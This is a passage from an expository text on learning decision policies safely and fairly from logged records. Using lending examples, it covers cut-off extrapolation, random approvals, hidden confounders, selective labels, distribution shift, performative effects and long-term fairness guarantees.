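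The American lender LendingClub had such a cut-off. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), it required a credit score of at least 660 in 2012. Of that year's 390,644 applications, 180,903 had scores below the minimum and another 23,097 had no standardized score. None of these led to a loan. More records made under the same rule would still not show what a loan does for someone with a score of 640.

Public agencies often choose fixed rules deliberately. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) mentions eligibility for food assistance and priority for liver transplants, where officials must be able to explain and defend each decision. A rule that always treats the same case the same way is easier to defend, but it makes importance weighting impossible.

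### Extrapolating past the cut-off

Ben-Michael and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about how outcomes vary between similar people. Where the new rule agrees with the old one, they use the recorded outcomes. Where it differs, they use the lowest average outcome that fits both the records and the assumption. If $\beta(X)$ and $\pi(X)$ stand for the decisions of the old and new rules, and costs are left aside, the worst case for the new rule is

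$$V_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\mathbf{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\pi(X)=\beta(X)\}\,I+\mathbf 1\{\pi(X)\neq\beta(X)\}\,L(\pi(X),X)\big],$$

where $L$ is that lowest average. The method picks the rule with the best worst case.

Suppose savings grow for 55 percent of borrowers with a score of exactly 660, and for 50 percent of refused applicants at every lower score. The bank assumes that the share of borrowers whose savings grow changes by at most one percentage point for every 10 points of credit score. At 640, that share would be between 53 and 57 percent, so a loan is better than a refusal even in the worst case. At 610, the lower limit is 50 percent, the same as for refused applicants, and at lower scores a loan might do harm. The safe rule therefore lowers the cut-off to 610. If the bank allowed for a change of two percentage points per 10 points of score, the cut-off would fall only to 635.

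More records would make the 55 and the 50 more precise, but the bank still couldn't tell which assumption is right, because nobody below 660 has a loan. Records of borrowers above 660 give some indication of how quickly outcomes change, but the pattern could be different below 660.

The bank could also assume that the effects of several risk factors add up. This assumption works best for rules that total up points. If no single factor decides the result, people with any given factor fall on both sides of the cut-off, so the bank can work out the factor's contribution on each side. Ben-Michael and colleagues expect their framework to be most useful for points-based rules.

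If the assumption is true and the old rule is one of the options, the chosen rule can't be worse than the old one, at least with unlimited data. It may still be much worse than the best possible rule. In one of Ben-Michael and colleagues' illustrations, an action helps everyone, but the old rule applied it only to people with scores of 10 or higher. The safe rule lowers that cutoff to 4 and raises welfare by 2.5 percent, while applying the action to everyone would have raised it by 4.2 percent.

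With limited data, their theorem allows the new rule to be worse by up to

$$8C\,\mathcal R_n+14C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest possible gain or loss from one case and $\mathcal R_n$ measures how flexible the set of rules is. This holds with probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the bounds on outcomes are wrong. For $\delta=0.05$ and 1,891 records, the second term alone is 0.56 when $C$ is 1, which is too large to reassure anyone. A bank could get a stricter guarantee by borrowing ELF's split and computing the chosen rule's worst case from the test set. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest tests of safety for given rules as future work.

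They applied their method to the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. One of its outputs is a flag for elevated risk of a new violent crime, which appears when a person's points for factors such as a current violent offense or a pending charge reach four. In a field experiment, one judge saw the assessment in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The experiment did not randomize the flag itself, so it did not create overlap between flagged and unflagged people with the same points. But it let the researchers make assumptions about the effect of showing the flag, which they consider easier to justify than assumptions about crime rates.

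The results depended heavily on how harmful the researchers had to assume a new violent crime is compared with raising the flag. If the crime is between 1 and 11 times as harmful, the method moves the threshold from four points to six, which removes 95 percent of the flags. If the crime is more harmful than that, the method keeps the old threshold. These results use 80 percent confidence and a rule of thumb for how quickly effects can change. When the researchers assigned the harm to the judge's use of cash bail instead of the flag, they found no safe improvement at any confidence level above zero. The same happened when they tried to improve the system's recommendations on cash bail.

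Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that their method protects only the average over everyone, so a bank that wants to protect group A would have to compute the worst case within that group.

### Deciding some cases at random

The bank can avoid such assumptions by approving a few applicants below its cut-off at random and logging the probability it used. This costs money and can also harm applicants. Suppose the bank approves 5 percent of 10,000 low-score applicants from group A. If savings grow for 30 percent of those who get loans and 50 percent of those who are refused, about 100 fewer of the 500 borrowers will see their savings grow than if the bank had refused them all.

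Fifty loans would usually have been enough to notice the harm, because the difference is 20 percentage points and the standard error of the borrowers' growth rate would be about 6.5. But with approvals that rare, a weight can reach 200, compared with 20 if the bank approves 5 percent. The bank can learn from a small trial that loans to these applicants are harmful, but it needs a larger trial to certify a classifier that would approve many of them.

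There is a serious moral objection to treating two people with identical files differently because of a random draw, especially when the decision can do lasting damage, as with bail. But a fixed rule can also harm people. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a racist initial policy that rejects everyone from a certain group. The policy produces no data about them, so the records cannot show that it was wrong.

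A lender has the strongest case for randomly approving applicants who fall just below the cut-off, because there it is least sure that refusal is right and an error would harm the applicant least. The lender could also tell applicants about the trial and stop it early if borrowers do badly. None of this would justify detaining people at random. The Dane County experiment used a milder kind of randomization, which varied the information available to the judge, who still made every decision.

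*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an algorithm can get without such a trial, using a simulated film recommender with 800 films that the old policy could show and 200 that it never showed. An algorithm that required high confidence in a policy's performance almost always met its safety requirement, but it barely recommended the new films. The paper proposes deploying several policies in succession. When earlier policies perform better than required, the algorithm uses some of that margin to try more new films. A bank could do the same with loans if its latest classifier had left group A well above the threshold, though it would have to wait two years for each round of outcomes.

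### Information that the file leaves out

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the past decision and the later outcome. Suppose a group of the bank's applicants have identical files, but half of them have collateral that the files don't mention. Loan officers learn about the collateral in conversation, and they approve 80 percent of the applicants who have it and 20 percent of those who don't.

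| | Share of applicants | Approved | Mean outcome if approved | Mean outcome if denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With collateral | 50% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Without collateral | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The officers give most of their loans to people who benefit, and the group's mean outcome is 0.66. Approving everyone would lower it to $\tfrac12(0.8+0.4)=0.60$.

The bank sees none of this in its file. Half of the applicants got loans, and four fifths of those borrowers had collateral, so the mean outcome among borrowers is $0.8\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.4=0.72$. The recorded approval probability is 0.5 for everyone, so each approval gets a weight of 2, and the estimate for approving everyone is also 0.72. The bank would conclude that approving everyone raises the group's mean from 0.66 to 0.72, but doing so would lower it to 0.60.

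If the outcome is again whether savings grew, ELF with a paired t test and a tolerance of 5 percent would pass this harmful policy with the following approximate probabilities:

| Test records | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

The proof of ELF's guarantee is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false. Among people with the same recorded features, a borrower's outcome depends on who made the decision, because the officers gave most of their loans to people with collateral and the new policy would not. Checking the average weight does not reveal the problem, because half of the records have a weight of 2 and half have a weight of 0, so the average is exactly 1. Doubly robust estimation also fails, because an outcome model fitted to the same file also predicts 0.72 for borrowers.

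Recording the collateral would solve the problem. Approvals would then have weights of 1.25 with collateral and 5 without, and the estimate would be 0.60. The bank needs the collateral data only to calculate the probability of each past decision, so the new classifier doesn't have to use it as a feature.

The result is different if the bank randomizes only the prediction and officers respond to it when making their decisions. Suppose a classifier gives each of these applicants a positive or negative prediction with equal probability. After a positive prediction, officers approve 90 percent of applicants with collateral and 40 percent of those without. After a negative prediction, they approve 70 percent of those with collateral and none of those without. Overall, they still approve 80 percent of applicants with collateral and 20 percent of those without. The mean outcome is 0.65 after a positive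 prediction and 0.67 after a negative one.

The officers still use hidden information, but collateral did not influence the prediction. The same share of applicants has collateral after either prediction, so the bank can correctly estimate from the records that giving everyone a positive prediction would lower the mean from 0.66 to 0.65. This works only if the bank applies the weights to the predictions and not to the officers' decisions. The estimate also holds only if officers still make the decisions and respond to predictions as they did before. If the bank removed the officers and approved everyone, the mean would be 0.60. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise distinguish a recommendation from a judge's decision, and treat both the decision and the outcome as consequences of the recommendation.

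### Allowing for a confounder of limited strength

Often nobody can recover the missing information. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, therefore ask the user how strong a hidden confounder might be, and look for a policy that would do no harm even in the worst case. They measure its strength with a sensitivity parameter, $\Gamma$, which limits how far the true odds of a past decision may differ from the odds implied by the file. If $\beta$ is the recorded probability of the decision and $e$ the true one, then

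$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\beta/(1-\beta)}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

A value of 1 means no hidden confounding. For larger values, the correct weight $1/e$ can lie anywhere between

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\left(\frac1\beta-1\right)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\left(\frac1\beta-1\right).$$

In the collateral example, $\beta$ is 0.5, so its odds are 1. The true odds of approval are 4 with collateral and 1/4 without, so $\Gamma=4$ is large enough to allow for them. The weights then range from 1.25, which is correct for applicants with collateral, to 5, which is correct for those without. The bank does not know which borrowers should get which weight, so it assumes the worst and gives the smallest weight to every borrower whose savings grew and the largest to every borrower whose savings did not. Kallus and Zhou divide by the sum of the weights, which gives a worst-case mean of $0.72/(0.72+0.28\,\Gamma)$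 for approving everyone.

| $\Gamma$ | Possible range of true approval probabilities | Worst-case mean if everyone is approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 1.32 | 43–57% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 33–67% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 20–80% | 0.39 |

The apparent improvement over 0.66 could disappear with a $\Gamma$ of only 1.32. A hidden factor that moved approval probabilities by seven percentage points in either direction might be enough.

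Sensitivity analysis long predates its use in policy learning. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) traces the model behind $\Gamma$ to work by Tan in 2006. Kallus and Zhou use this model to search for the policy whose worst-case result compares best with a chosen baseline, such as treating nobody. They prove that if $\Gamma$ is large enough and the baseline is among the policies searched, the chosen policy is, with high probability, no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as records accumulate.

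The baseline must be a rule that uses only recorded features, so the officers' own decisions cannot serve as the baseline. A rule that approved half of the applicants at random would match the officers' approval rate but give a mean of 0.60 instead of 0.66. A bank that wants to do at least as well as its officers should compare the worst case with their recorded average.

The bank could also build $\Gamma$ into ELF's own test. If outcomes are never negative, it can replace each inverse probability $1/\beta$ with the smallest value that $\Gamma$ allows. Each record then gives an independent estimate that is correct or too low on average, so Hoeffding's inequality still limits the probability of returning a harmful classifier. With $\Gamma = 4$, the estimates for approving everyone in the collateral example would average 0.45, far below the required 0.66.

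Kallus and Zhou were able to check their method against a randomized trial, which is rarely possible. The Women's Health Initiative studied hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a clinical trial. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent, but the researchers had to stop the trial's hormone therapy arm early because heart disease had become dangerously frequent. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. Their outcome combined blood pressure with an invented bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits.

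The confounding in this test was real, but the bonus determined how much there was to gain from treatment. With a small bonus, the robust rules avoided harm but gained nothing. With a moderate bonus, rules that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust rules did better for some values of $\Gamma$. With a large bonus, treating most women was the right choice, and the robust rules did worse than those that ignored confounding.

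The records do not determine the right value of $\Gamma$. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the Women's Health Initiative data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age had a larger effect. If the user believes that no hidden factor matters more than these variables, a $\Gamma$ of about 1.2 would be reasonable. However, that value would not have protected the applicants in the collateral example, because approving everyone still looks like an improvement until $\Gamma$ reaches 1.32.

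If $\Gamma$ is set too high, the bank misses good policies. Kallus and Zhou define the true probability $e$ in terms of the outcome a person would have after the decision. The officers in the example approve 60 percent of the applicants whose savings would grow with a loan and 35 percent of the rest, so a $\Gamma$ of 1.86 is enough. That value gives a worst case of 0.58, close to the true 0.60, while a $\Gamma$ of 4 gives 0.39. The bank could only calculate the 1.86 if it already knew what the file leaves out. Kallus and Zhou therefore recommend plotting how policies trained with different values of $\Gamma$ would perform under stronger and weaker confounding, so that the user can see how much extra caution reduces performance.

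### Labels only for approved applicants

Even a bank with overlap and no hidden confounders lacks repayment labels for the people it refused. This is the problem of selective labels. In the LendingClub data, repayment is unknown for 337,277 of the 390,644 applications, or 86 percent. ELF needs labels for some of its tasks but not for others:

| Part of ELF | Needs repayment labels? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the search for a candidate | Yes |
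| Minimum accuracy as a constraint | Yes |
| Limits on differences in false positive rates | Yes |
| Minimum expected savings for applicants who would repay | Yes |
| Minimum expected savings for all of group A | No |
| Equal approval rates | No |

The guarantee about group A's savings therefore holds without any repayment labels. The label appears in Weber and colleagues' proof only to describe the people whose outcomes are averaged. The bank must still find out the savings of applicants it refused. If it can look up savings only for its own borrowers, it can't estimate the constraint.

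Missing labels mainly affect how well the classifier predicts repayment. If the bank measures accuracy only among approved applicants, the figure may be misleading for the whole population. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found such systematic errors in evaluations of the accuracy and fairness of credit algorithms.

Fairness measures can become meaningless when they are computed only on approved applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that the true positive rate among these applicants is 100 percent in every group, so the difference in equal opportunity is always zero. An algorithm trained to reduce unfairness among approved applicants could therefore appear to succeed without making decisions any fairer.

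Retraining on new borrowers doesn't necessarily correct such errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one type of person whenever its setting is positive, and all of these people have positive labels. A higher setting always fits these labels better, so retraining raises it to the highest value allowed. The data never include the rejected people, whose labels might have shown that this was a mistake.

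Kilbertus and colleagues prove a more general result about cut-offs. Suppose the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, and the old rule rejects a group whose members would repay with probability 0.9. Loans to them would be profitable, but the labeled data contain none, so a rule scores no higher on those data for approving the group. A rule that keeps rejecting them can therefore look like the best available, no matter how many labels the bank collects.

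Their solution is to learn a decision rule directly, instead of predicting repayment and then applying a cut-off. The rule is random and gives every part of the population some chance of a loan, so the bank keeps collecting labels from any part it might be wrong about. To encourage fairness, they penalize differences in benefits between groups. In experiments with synthetic and real data, this approach did better than prediction with a cut-off when the predictions were imperfect.

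A bank that already makes random decisions can correct for missing labels with the same probabilities it logs for ELF. In the original group A example, 200 of 500 low-score applicants and 400 of 500 high-score applicants got loans. If the bank weights each borrower's label by the inverse of the approval probability, each low-score borrower counts 2.5 times and each high-score borrower counts 1.25 times. Each set of borrowers then represents 500 applicants, and the weighted error rate is an unbiased estimate for the whole group.

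The bank could also measure performance by profit instead of accuracy, since Weber and colleagues allow any performance measure. It neither makes nor loses money on applicants it refuses, so it needs labels only for the people the new classifier would approve. Correctly refusing someone who would default counts toward accuracy but adds nothing to profit.

If random approvals are out of the question, the bank can predict the missing labels, but errors in those predictions distort any comparison between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that for the share of people who would repay, the measured gap between groups 1 and 0 equals the true gap plus

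$$r_1\varepsilon_1-r_0\varepsilon_0,$$

where $r$ is a group's refusal rate and $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the predictions for its refused members. Suppose the bank refuses 60 percent of group A, and its model underestimates their repayment rate by 10 percentage points. Even if the model is perfect for group B, group A's overall repayment rate then looks six points lower than it is.

The true gap stays within a limit $\omega$ if the measured gap and the distortion are each at most $\omega/2$. Nobody can observe the distortion, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* bounds it with data from people accepted under any earlier policy, reweighted to resemble the people refused now. In simulations based partly on real data, an algorithm using this approach performed almost as well as one given every label. The approach needs an earlier policy that sometimes accepted people like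 those now refused, and it assumes that, given the recorded features, decisions did not depend on repayment.

That assumption fails when loan officers know things about applicants that are not in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination of missing labels and hidden information. It gives a single answer only if the labels are missing at random given the recorded features and similar people always had some chance of either decision. Without these conditions, it derives only a range of possible values, which would remain even if the bank had unlimited records.

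## When the population changes or outcomes take years

Nearly every method so far assumes that future applicants are drawn from the same population as those in the records. Weber and colleagues name this as a limitation of ELF, whose guarantee holds only if the world has not changed between when the records were collected and when the new classifier is used. Delayed outcomes make this assumption less plausible, because the records are already old by the time they are complete. If the bank logs decisions in 2024 and 2025 and looks up savings two years after each, it gets the last outcome at the end of 2027. A classifier it starts using in 2028 will affect savings in 2030, but the records describe savings in 2026 and 2027.

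In the group A example, half of the applicants have low scores. The new classifier approves fewer of them than the old one and more of the others, which raises the group's mean outcome from 0.53 to 0.565. Now suppose rents rise after the bank has collected its records, and savings grow for only 30 percent of refused low-score applicants instead of 50. The means become

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{old:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.4\cdot 0.3+0.6\cdot 0.3)+\tfrac12(0.8\cdot 0.7+0.2\cdot 0.4)=0.47,\\
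\text{new:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.2\cdot 0.3+0.8\cdot 0.3)+\tfrac12(0.9\cdot 0.7+0.1\cdot 0.4)=0.485.
\end{aligned}$$

The new classifier now falls below the threshold of 0.53, the old classifier's mean before rents rose, but going back to the old classifier would make group A even worse off. The bank has broken its promise if it promised that at least 53 percent of the group would see their savings grow, but not if it promised only to do no worse than the old classifier would have done.

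The paired differences from the discussion of smaller samples test the second promise, and they are less sensitive to changing conditions. If all four growth rates fall by ten percentage points, both means fall by 0.10 and the difference stays at 0.035. The comparison can still be wrong if a change affects borrowers and refused applicants differently. Suppose $r$ is the growth rate among refused low-score applicants and the other rates stay the same. The new classifier's advantage is then $0.1r-0.015$. When $r$ is below 15 percent, the new classifier is the worse of the two because it refuses more of these applicants.

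### A different mix of applicants

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, extend Seldonian classification to cases where some types of people become more or less common among the people being classified, but people of each type stay the same. The user of their algorithm, Shifty, specifies the attribute whose distribution will change and the new share of each type, either exactly or as a range.

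When the new share of each type of person is known exactly, the test weights each record by that type's new share divided by its old share. Giguere and colleagues use this factor to enforce static fairness criteria, but it can also multiply ELF's importance weight. Suppose the bank expects low-score applicants to make up 60 percent of group A instead of 50. Low-score records then get a factor of 1.2 and high-score records a factor of 0.8, and the new classifier's mean falls from 0.565 to 0.544.

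When the mix is known only to lie within a range, the test computes the upper bound on unfairness for every mix in the range and uses the largest. This needs no correction for testing many mixes, because only one of them will be true and the largest bound is at least as high as the bound for that one. But it can require far more data. If the low-score share could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent, the worst case has a mean of 0.5335, barely above the threshold. The t bound would then need about 82,000 test records from group A for an even chance of passing, up from 722.

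Comparing the new classifier with the old one avoids this problem here, because the new one is better for both low-score and high-score applicants, and so for any mix of them. But the classifier in the earlier example that approved 60 percent of low-score applicants and all high-score ones harms the first type and helps the second. It therefore loses its advantage once low-score applicants exceed 60 percent of the group.

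A constraint on group A's own average is affected by changes in the mix of people within the group, but not by growth of the group as a whole. The guarantee does not cover rising rents, because they change what happens to applicants of a given type. It also does not cover a shift in an attribute that the user did not name, unless people who share the named attribute remain alike.

### Outcomes that drift

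Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, adapt the Seldonian scheme to gradual change. Their algorithm, SPIN, searches for a candidate with one part of the data and tests it with another, as ELF does, but it compares forecasts instead of past averages:

1. For each past case, in order of time, use importance weights to estimate how the candidate and the existing policy would have performed.
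2. Fit a smooth curve to each series and extend both curves to the date of interest.
3. Compute a lower bound for the candidate's forecast and an upper bound for the existing policy's, each with half of the permitted error probability.
4. Switch to the candidate only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

The bounds come from the wild bootstrap, which flips the sign of each of the fitted curve's errors at random, refits the curve and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting forecasts indicates how uncertain the original forecast is.

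A bank could forecast the paired difference directly, which would need only one bound. Suppose the growth rate among refused low-score applicants starts at 50 percent and falls by five percentage points a year. The new classifier's advantage then falls from 0.035 in the first year to 0.020 in the fourth, and reaches zero in the eighth. A test that assumes no change would estimate the advantage at 0.0275, with a margin of error that shrinks as records are added. A straight line fitted to the four years correctly predicts zero for year eight, but that forecast has about 25 times the variance of the four-year average, so the bank would need about 25 times as many records for the same margin of error.

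SPIN also assumes that the change comes from outside, that the trend continues without sudden breaks, and that chance deviations from the trend are independent. Independence is doubtful in lending, because a recession affects everyone who applied that year. The bank may learn little more about the economy from ten thousand applicants over four years than it would from four observations. Even if all the assumptions hold, Chandak and colleagues prove only that the intervals approach the right confidence level as the number of cases grows.

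A safety test that ignores drift can fail more often than intended. Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender system with seasonal changes in a user's interests and aimed for a failure rate of at most 5 percent. A test that assumed no change chose a worse policy 19.8 percent of the time at the slowest speed of change and 11.9 percent at the fastest. SPIN's rates were 4.7 and 6.6 percent. The test that ignored drift failed more often at the slowest speed because it did not detect the change. At the fastest speed, large fluctuations widened its confidence intervals, so it switched policies less often. When the user's interests did not change, this simpler test found larger improvements than SPIN did.

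Some changes recur, such as holiday spending. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's future value from records that share a time feature with the target date. To judge lending next December, a bank would use records from earlier Decembers, each weighted by about 12, and add a model of outcomes to correct for other changes. The remaining bias is the true change in outcomes since those Decembers minus the change the model predicts. The method therefore works well for repeating patterns, but it handles a lasting trend only as well as the model does. It doesn't include a test that limits the chance of an unfair result.

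Old records can also help when recent ones are scarce. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) considers a decision-maker with plenty of old data and a small new sample. The decision-maker can train a model of outcomes on the old data and use the new sample to correct the model's errors, much as in doubly robust estimation. The aim is a confidence interval for the policy's current value that holds whatever the old data were like. For the bank, however, even the newest complete record describes a decision made two years ago.

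After switching, the bank can keep comparing the two classifiers without using the old one for any decisions. If the new classifier also makes randomized decisions and the bank logs their probabilities, the bank can reverse the weights and use the new records to estimate how the old classifier would have performed under the same conditions. In the original group A example, about 144 records would give the paired t test an even chance of confirming that the new classifier is better. This comparison catches drift that a forecast missed, but only after two years of possible harm.

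### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

Weber and colleagues allow any measure of delayed impact that the bank can observe and quantify, so the bank could use savings after six months instead of two years, which would make its records much more recent. But ELF's guarantee would then apply to savings after six months, and drawing conclusions about savings after two years would require a stronger assumption.

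Let $S$ be the early outcome, or proxy, and $I$ the late one. The bank can use old records to learn $h(x,s)$, the average late outcome of people with features $x$ and early outcome $s$. It can then replace each missing late outcome with $h(X,S)$. This works if

$$\Pr(I\mid X,S,\hat Y)=\Pr(I\mid X,S),$$

and if the relationship between early and late outcomes has not changed since the old records. In words, once we know a person's features and savings after six months, knowing whether that person got a loan must not help us predict savings after two years. Everything the loan does to the later outcome has to pass through the earlier one.

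Loans can easily violate this, because borrowers get the money first and repay it later. The figures below are invented for low-score applicants and are consistent with the growth rates used so far.

| | Savings up after 6 months | Of those, up after 2 years | Of the rest, up after 2 years | All, up after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a loan | 60% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Refused | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |

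Loans look helpful after six months but are harmful after two years. Learning $h$ from the old records does not fix this. The old classifier approved 40 percent of applicants. Among all applicants, 60 percent of those who were ahead after six months were also ahead after two years, as were about 25 percent of the rest. These averages predict that 46 percent of borrowers and 39 percent of refused applicants will be ahead after two years, when borrowers are actually less likely to be ahead.

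The bank can look for this problem in its old records by comparing borrowers and refused applicants with the same features and six-month savings. A clear difference in their two-year outcomes rules the proxy out. If there is no difference, the proxy was adequate for past loans, unless a hidden confounder masks the problem. A new kind of loan with repayments that start later could still change how six-month savings relate to two-year outcomes. The bank would also have to include the error in $h$ in its confidence bound, or the limit on unfair results would be too optimistic.

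### Change that the classifier causes

Some changes, such as rising rents, happen whichever classifier the bank uses, but others depend on the bank's decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind passive and the second active. Its method is one of the few that try to learn active change from records. The method estimates how a policy would have performed in past periods, learns how performance in one period depends on what came before, and uses that dependence to predict future performance. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that this dependence persists.

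The simplest case is when people return with changed features. Suppose everyone in group A applies again every two years, with a high score if their savings grew and a low score otherwise. If the growth rates stay the same, the group's mean eventually settles at 0.538 under the old classifier and 0.582 under the new one. The new classifier's advantage grows from 0.035 to 0.044 because it produces more high-score applicants. ELF's guarantee covers only the first round. To calculate the effects in later rounds, the bank has to know how scores change, which it can learn from its records only if it can link repeated applications by the same person.

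People may also react to the classifier itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that change the data they are later applied to. In its lending example, a bank may charge more interest to a customer it classes as risky, making that customer more likely to default. Other customers may change their payment habits to get a better score. New applicants with good payment habits would then differ from past applicants with the same habits, so the recorded outcomes would be a poor guide.

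A third kind of reaction involves other applicants. Suppose a share $s$ of the applicants in a town get loans to open shops. Savings grow for half of those without a loan and for a share $0.7-0.4s$ of those with one, because more shops mean more competition. The mean is then

$$0.5+0.2s-0.4s^2.$$

If the old classifier approved 10 percent of applicants at random, the records show growth for 66 percent of borrowers. Importance weighting therefore estimates a mean of 0.66 for approving everyone, but the true mean would be 0.30. The outcome of a loan here depends on which classifier the bank uses, which violates one of Weber and colleagues' assumptions.

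Retraining may not help. After the bank approves everyone, the new records show that loans do harm, so the next classifier refuses nearly everyone, and the one after that approves them again. If the bank adjusts in small steps, it settles at $s=0.5$, where savings grow for half of borrowers and half of non-borrowers. Researchers call this model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best choice for the data it produces. But the group's mean is 0.50, no better than without loans. The performatively optimal model, which has the best result when we judge each model on the data it produces, approves only a quarter of applicants and gives a mean of 0.525.

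According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, repeated retraining usually finds a stable model when people's reactions are smooth enough, but finding the optimal model is usually much harder because it requires exploring how people react to the whole range of models. If the bank knows these reactions well enough to simulate them, it can test models on a computer. Otherwise it has to try different classifiers on real applicants.

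Limited budgets create another dependence between applicants. Suppose the bank can fund only some of the loans that the new classifier approves and draws lots among those approved. If it funds a share $f$, group A's mean is $0.45+0.115f$, which is below 0.53 when $f$ is less than about 70 percent. The share could fall that low just because more people from group B apply. The bank can account for a lottery by using the probability of receiving a loan in its importance weights. This adjustment is harder if the bank ranks applicants instead, because each applicant's chance then depends on who else applied that month.

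### Learning while making decisions

Most research on fairness over many rounds of decisions does not work from past records. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) note in *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* that most of these methods learn how people respond to decisions by training repeatedly while in use. This raises the question of how much unfairness the learning period may cause.

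Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, aim for fairness to hold with high probability at all times, including while the algorithm learns. They begin with a policy that is fair under cautious assumptions about the unknown dynamics, use it to gather data, and then commit to a better policy. Because of this caution, they can only show that the final policy performs well compared with policies that meet a fairness limit four times as strict. Their approach also suits only problems with a limited number of distinct states and decisions.

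Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, remove that restriction but accept some violations. They treat the whole population as the state and the choice of a classifier as the action. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds each and updates its estimates of future loss and unfairness after every episode. It favors options it knows little about, so that it learns their effects. With high probability, the total amount by which it violates the fairness constraint is at most a constant, apart from logarithmic factors, times

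$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe the population and the classifier. The total can keep growing, but the average per episode shrinks. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on that average.

This guarantee is much weaker than ELF's guarantee for a single classifier. Early classifiers may be very unfair as long as later ones are fair enough to lower the average. Since an episode's violation cannot exceed $H$, the bound is informative only when $K$ is larger than about $H^2d^3$, ignoring constants. For ten rounds and ten features, that is 100,000 episodes. A lender that waits two years for each outcome would need 20 years to complete one ten-round episode.

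The proof also requires the population's next state and the rewards to be linear in the features, which Yin and colleagues say is often not true in real applications. They tested the algorithm on simulated populations, where it learned to give up some early accuracy to raise both groups' qualification rates. They write that truly validating it would require deploying it on real people, which may be "practically and ethically fraught".

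*Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* applies a similar approach to limited budgets. At most $B$ people can receive help in any round, and each person's condition changes at random, with probabilities that depend on whether they are helped. The algorithm, Fair-UCRL, maximizes total reward while aiming to help each person in at least a set share of rounds. With high probability, total violations of this requirement grow more slowly than the number of rounds. However, the requirement covers only how often people receive help, so someone could get loans as often as required and still be worse off.

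Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure the long-term gap between groups as the difference in their total gains in qualifications over all rounds. They split this gap into a spurious part and the policy's direct and indirect effects. Suppose group B gains 40 points on average and group A gains 25. If nobody received loans, B would still gain 10 and A would gain 4, so 6 points of the 15-point gap are spurious, meaning they come from circumstances the policy did not create. The other 9 might consist of a direct effect of 5 points, which follow immediately from the loans, and an indirect effect of 4 points, which arise because earlier loans put group B in a better position for later gains.

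A bank can use this split to see which part of the gap it can change. Making loans equally useful to both groups may reduce the direct part, but it would not change the 6 points that exist without any loans. The policy would have to favor group A to close the whole gap. Lear and Zhang train policies with a penalty on the squared gap and balance this against benefit fairness, the requirement that people who would benefit equally from a loan have equal chances of getting one. They find that the two aims need not conflict. However, a penalty discourages a gap but does not limit the probability that one remains.

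### When a fairer cut-off also pays

When researchers know how decisions change people's scores, they can calculate how much profit a lender loses over time by meeting a fairness requirement. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) extends the one-step lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds and limits the gap between the groups' average scores. In a single round, meeting the limit can cost a lender almost all of its profit, even if the groups start with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds, simple investment policies can close the gap at a low cost.

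These policies approve loans that are expected to raise the applicant's score but lose the lender money. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying. With the gains and losses from the first section, a loan raises the applicant's score by 18.75 points on average and loses the bank 0.25 on average. If repayment makes the applicant creditworthy, the bank can recover that loss on later loans.

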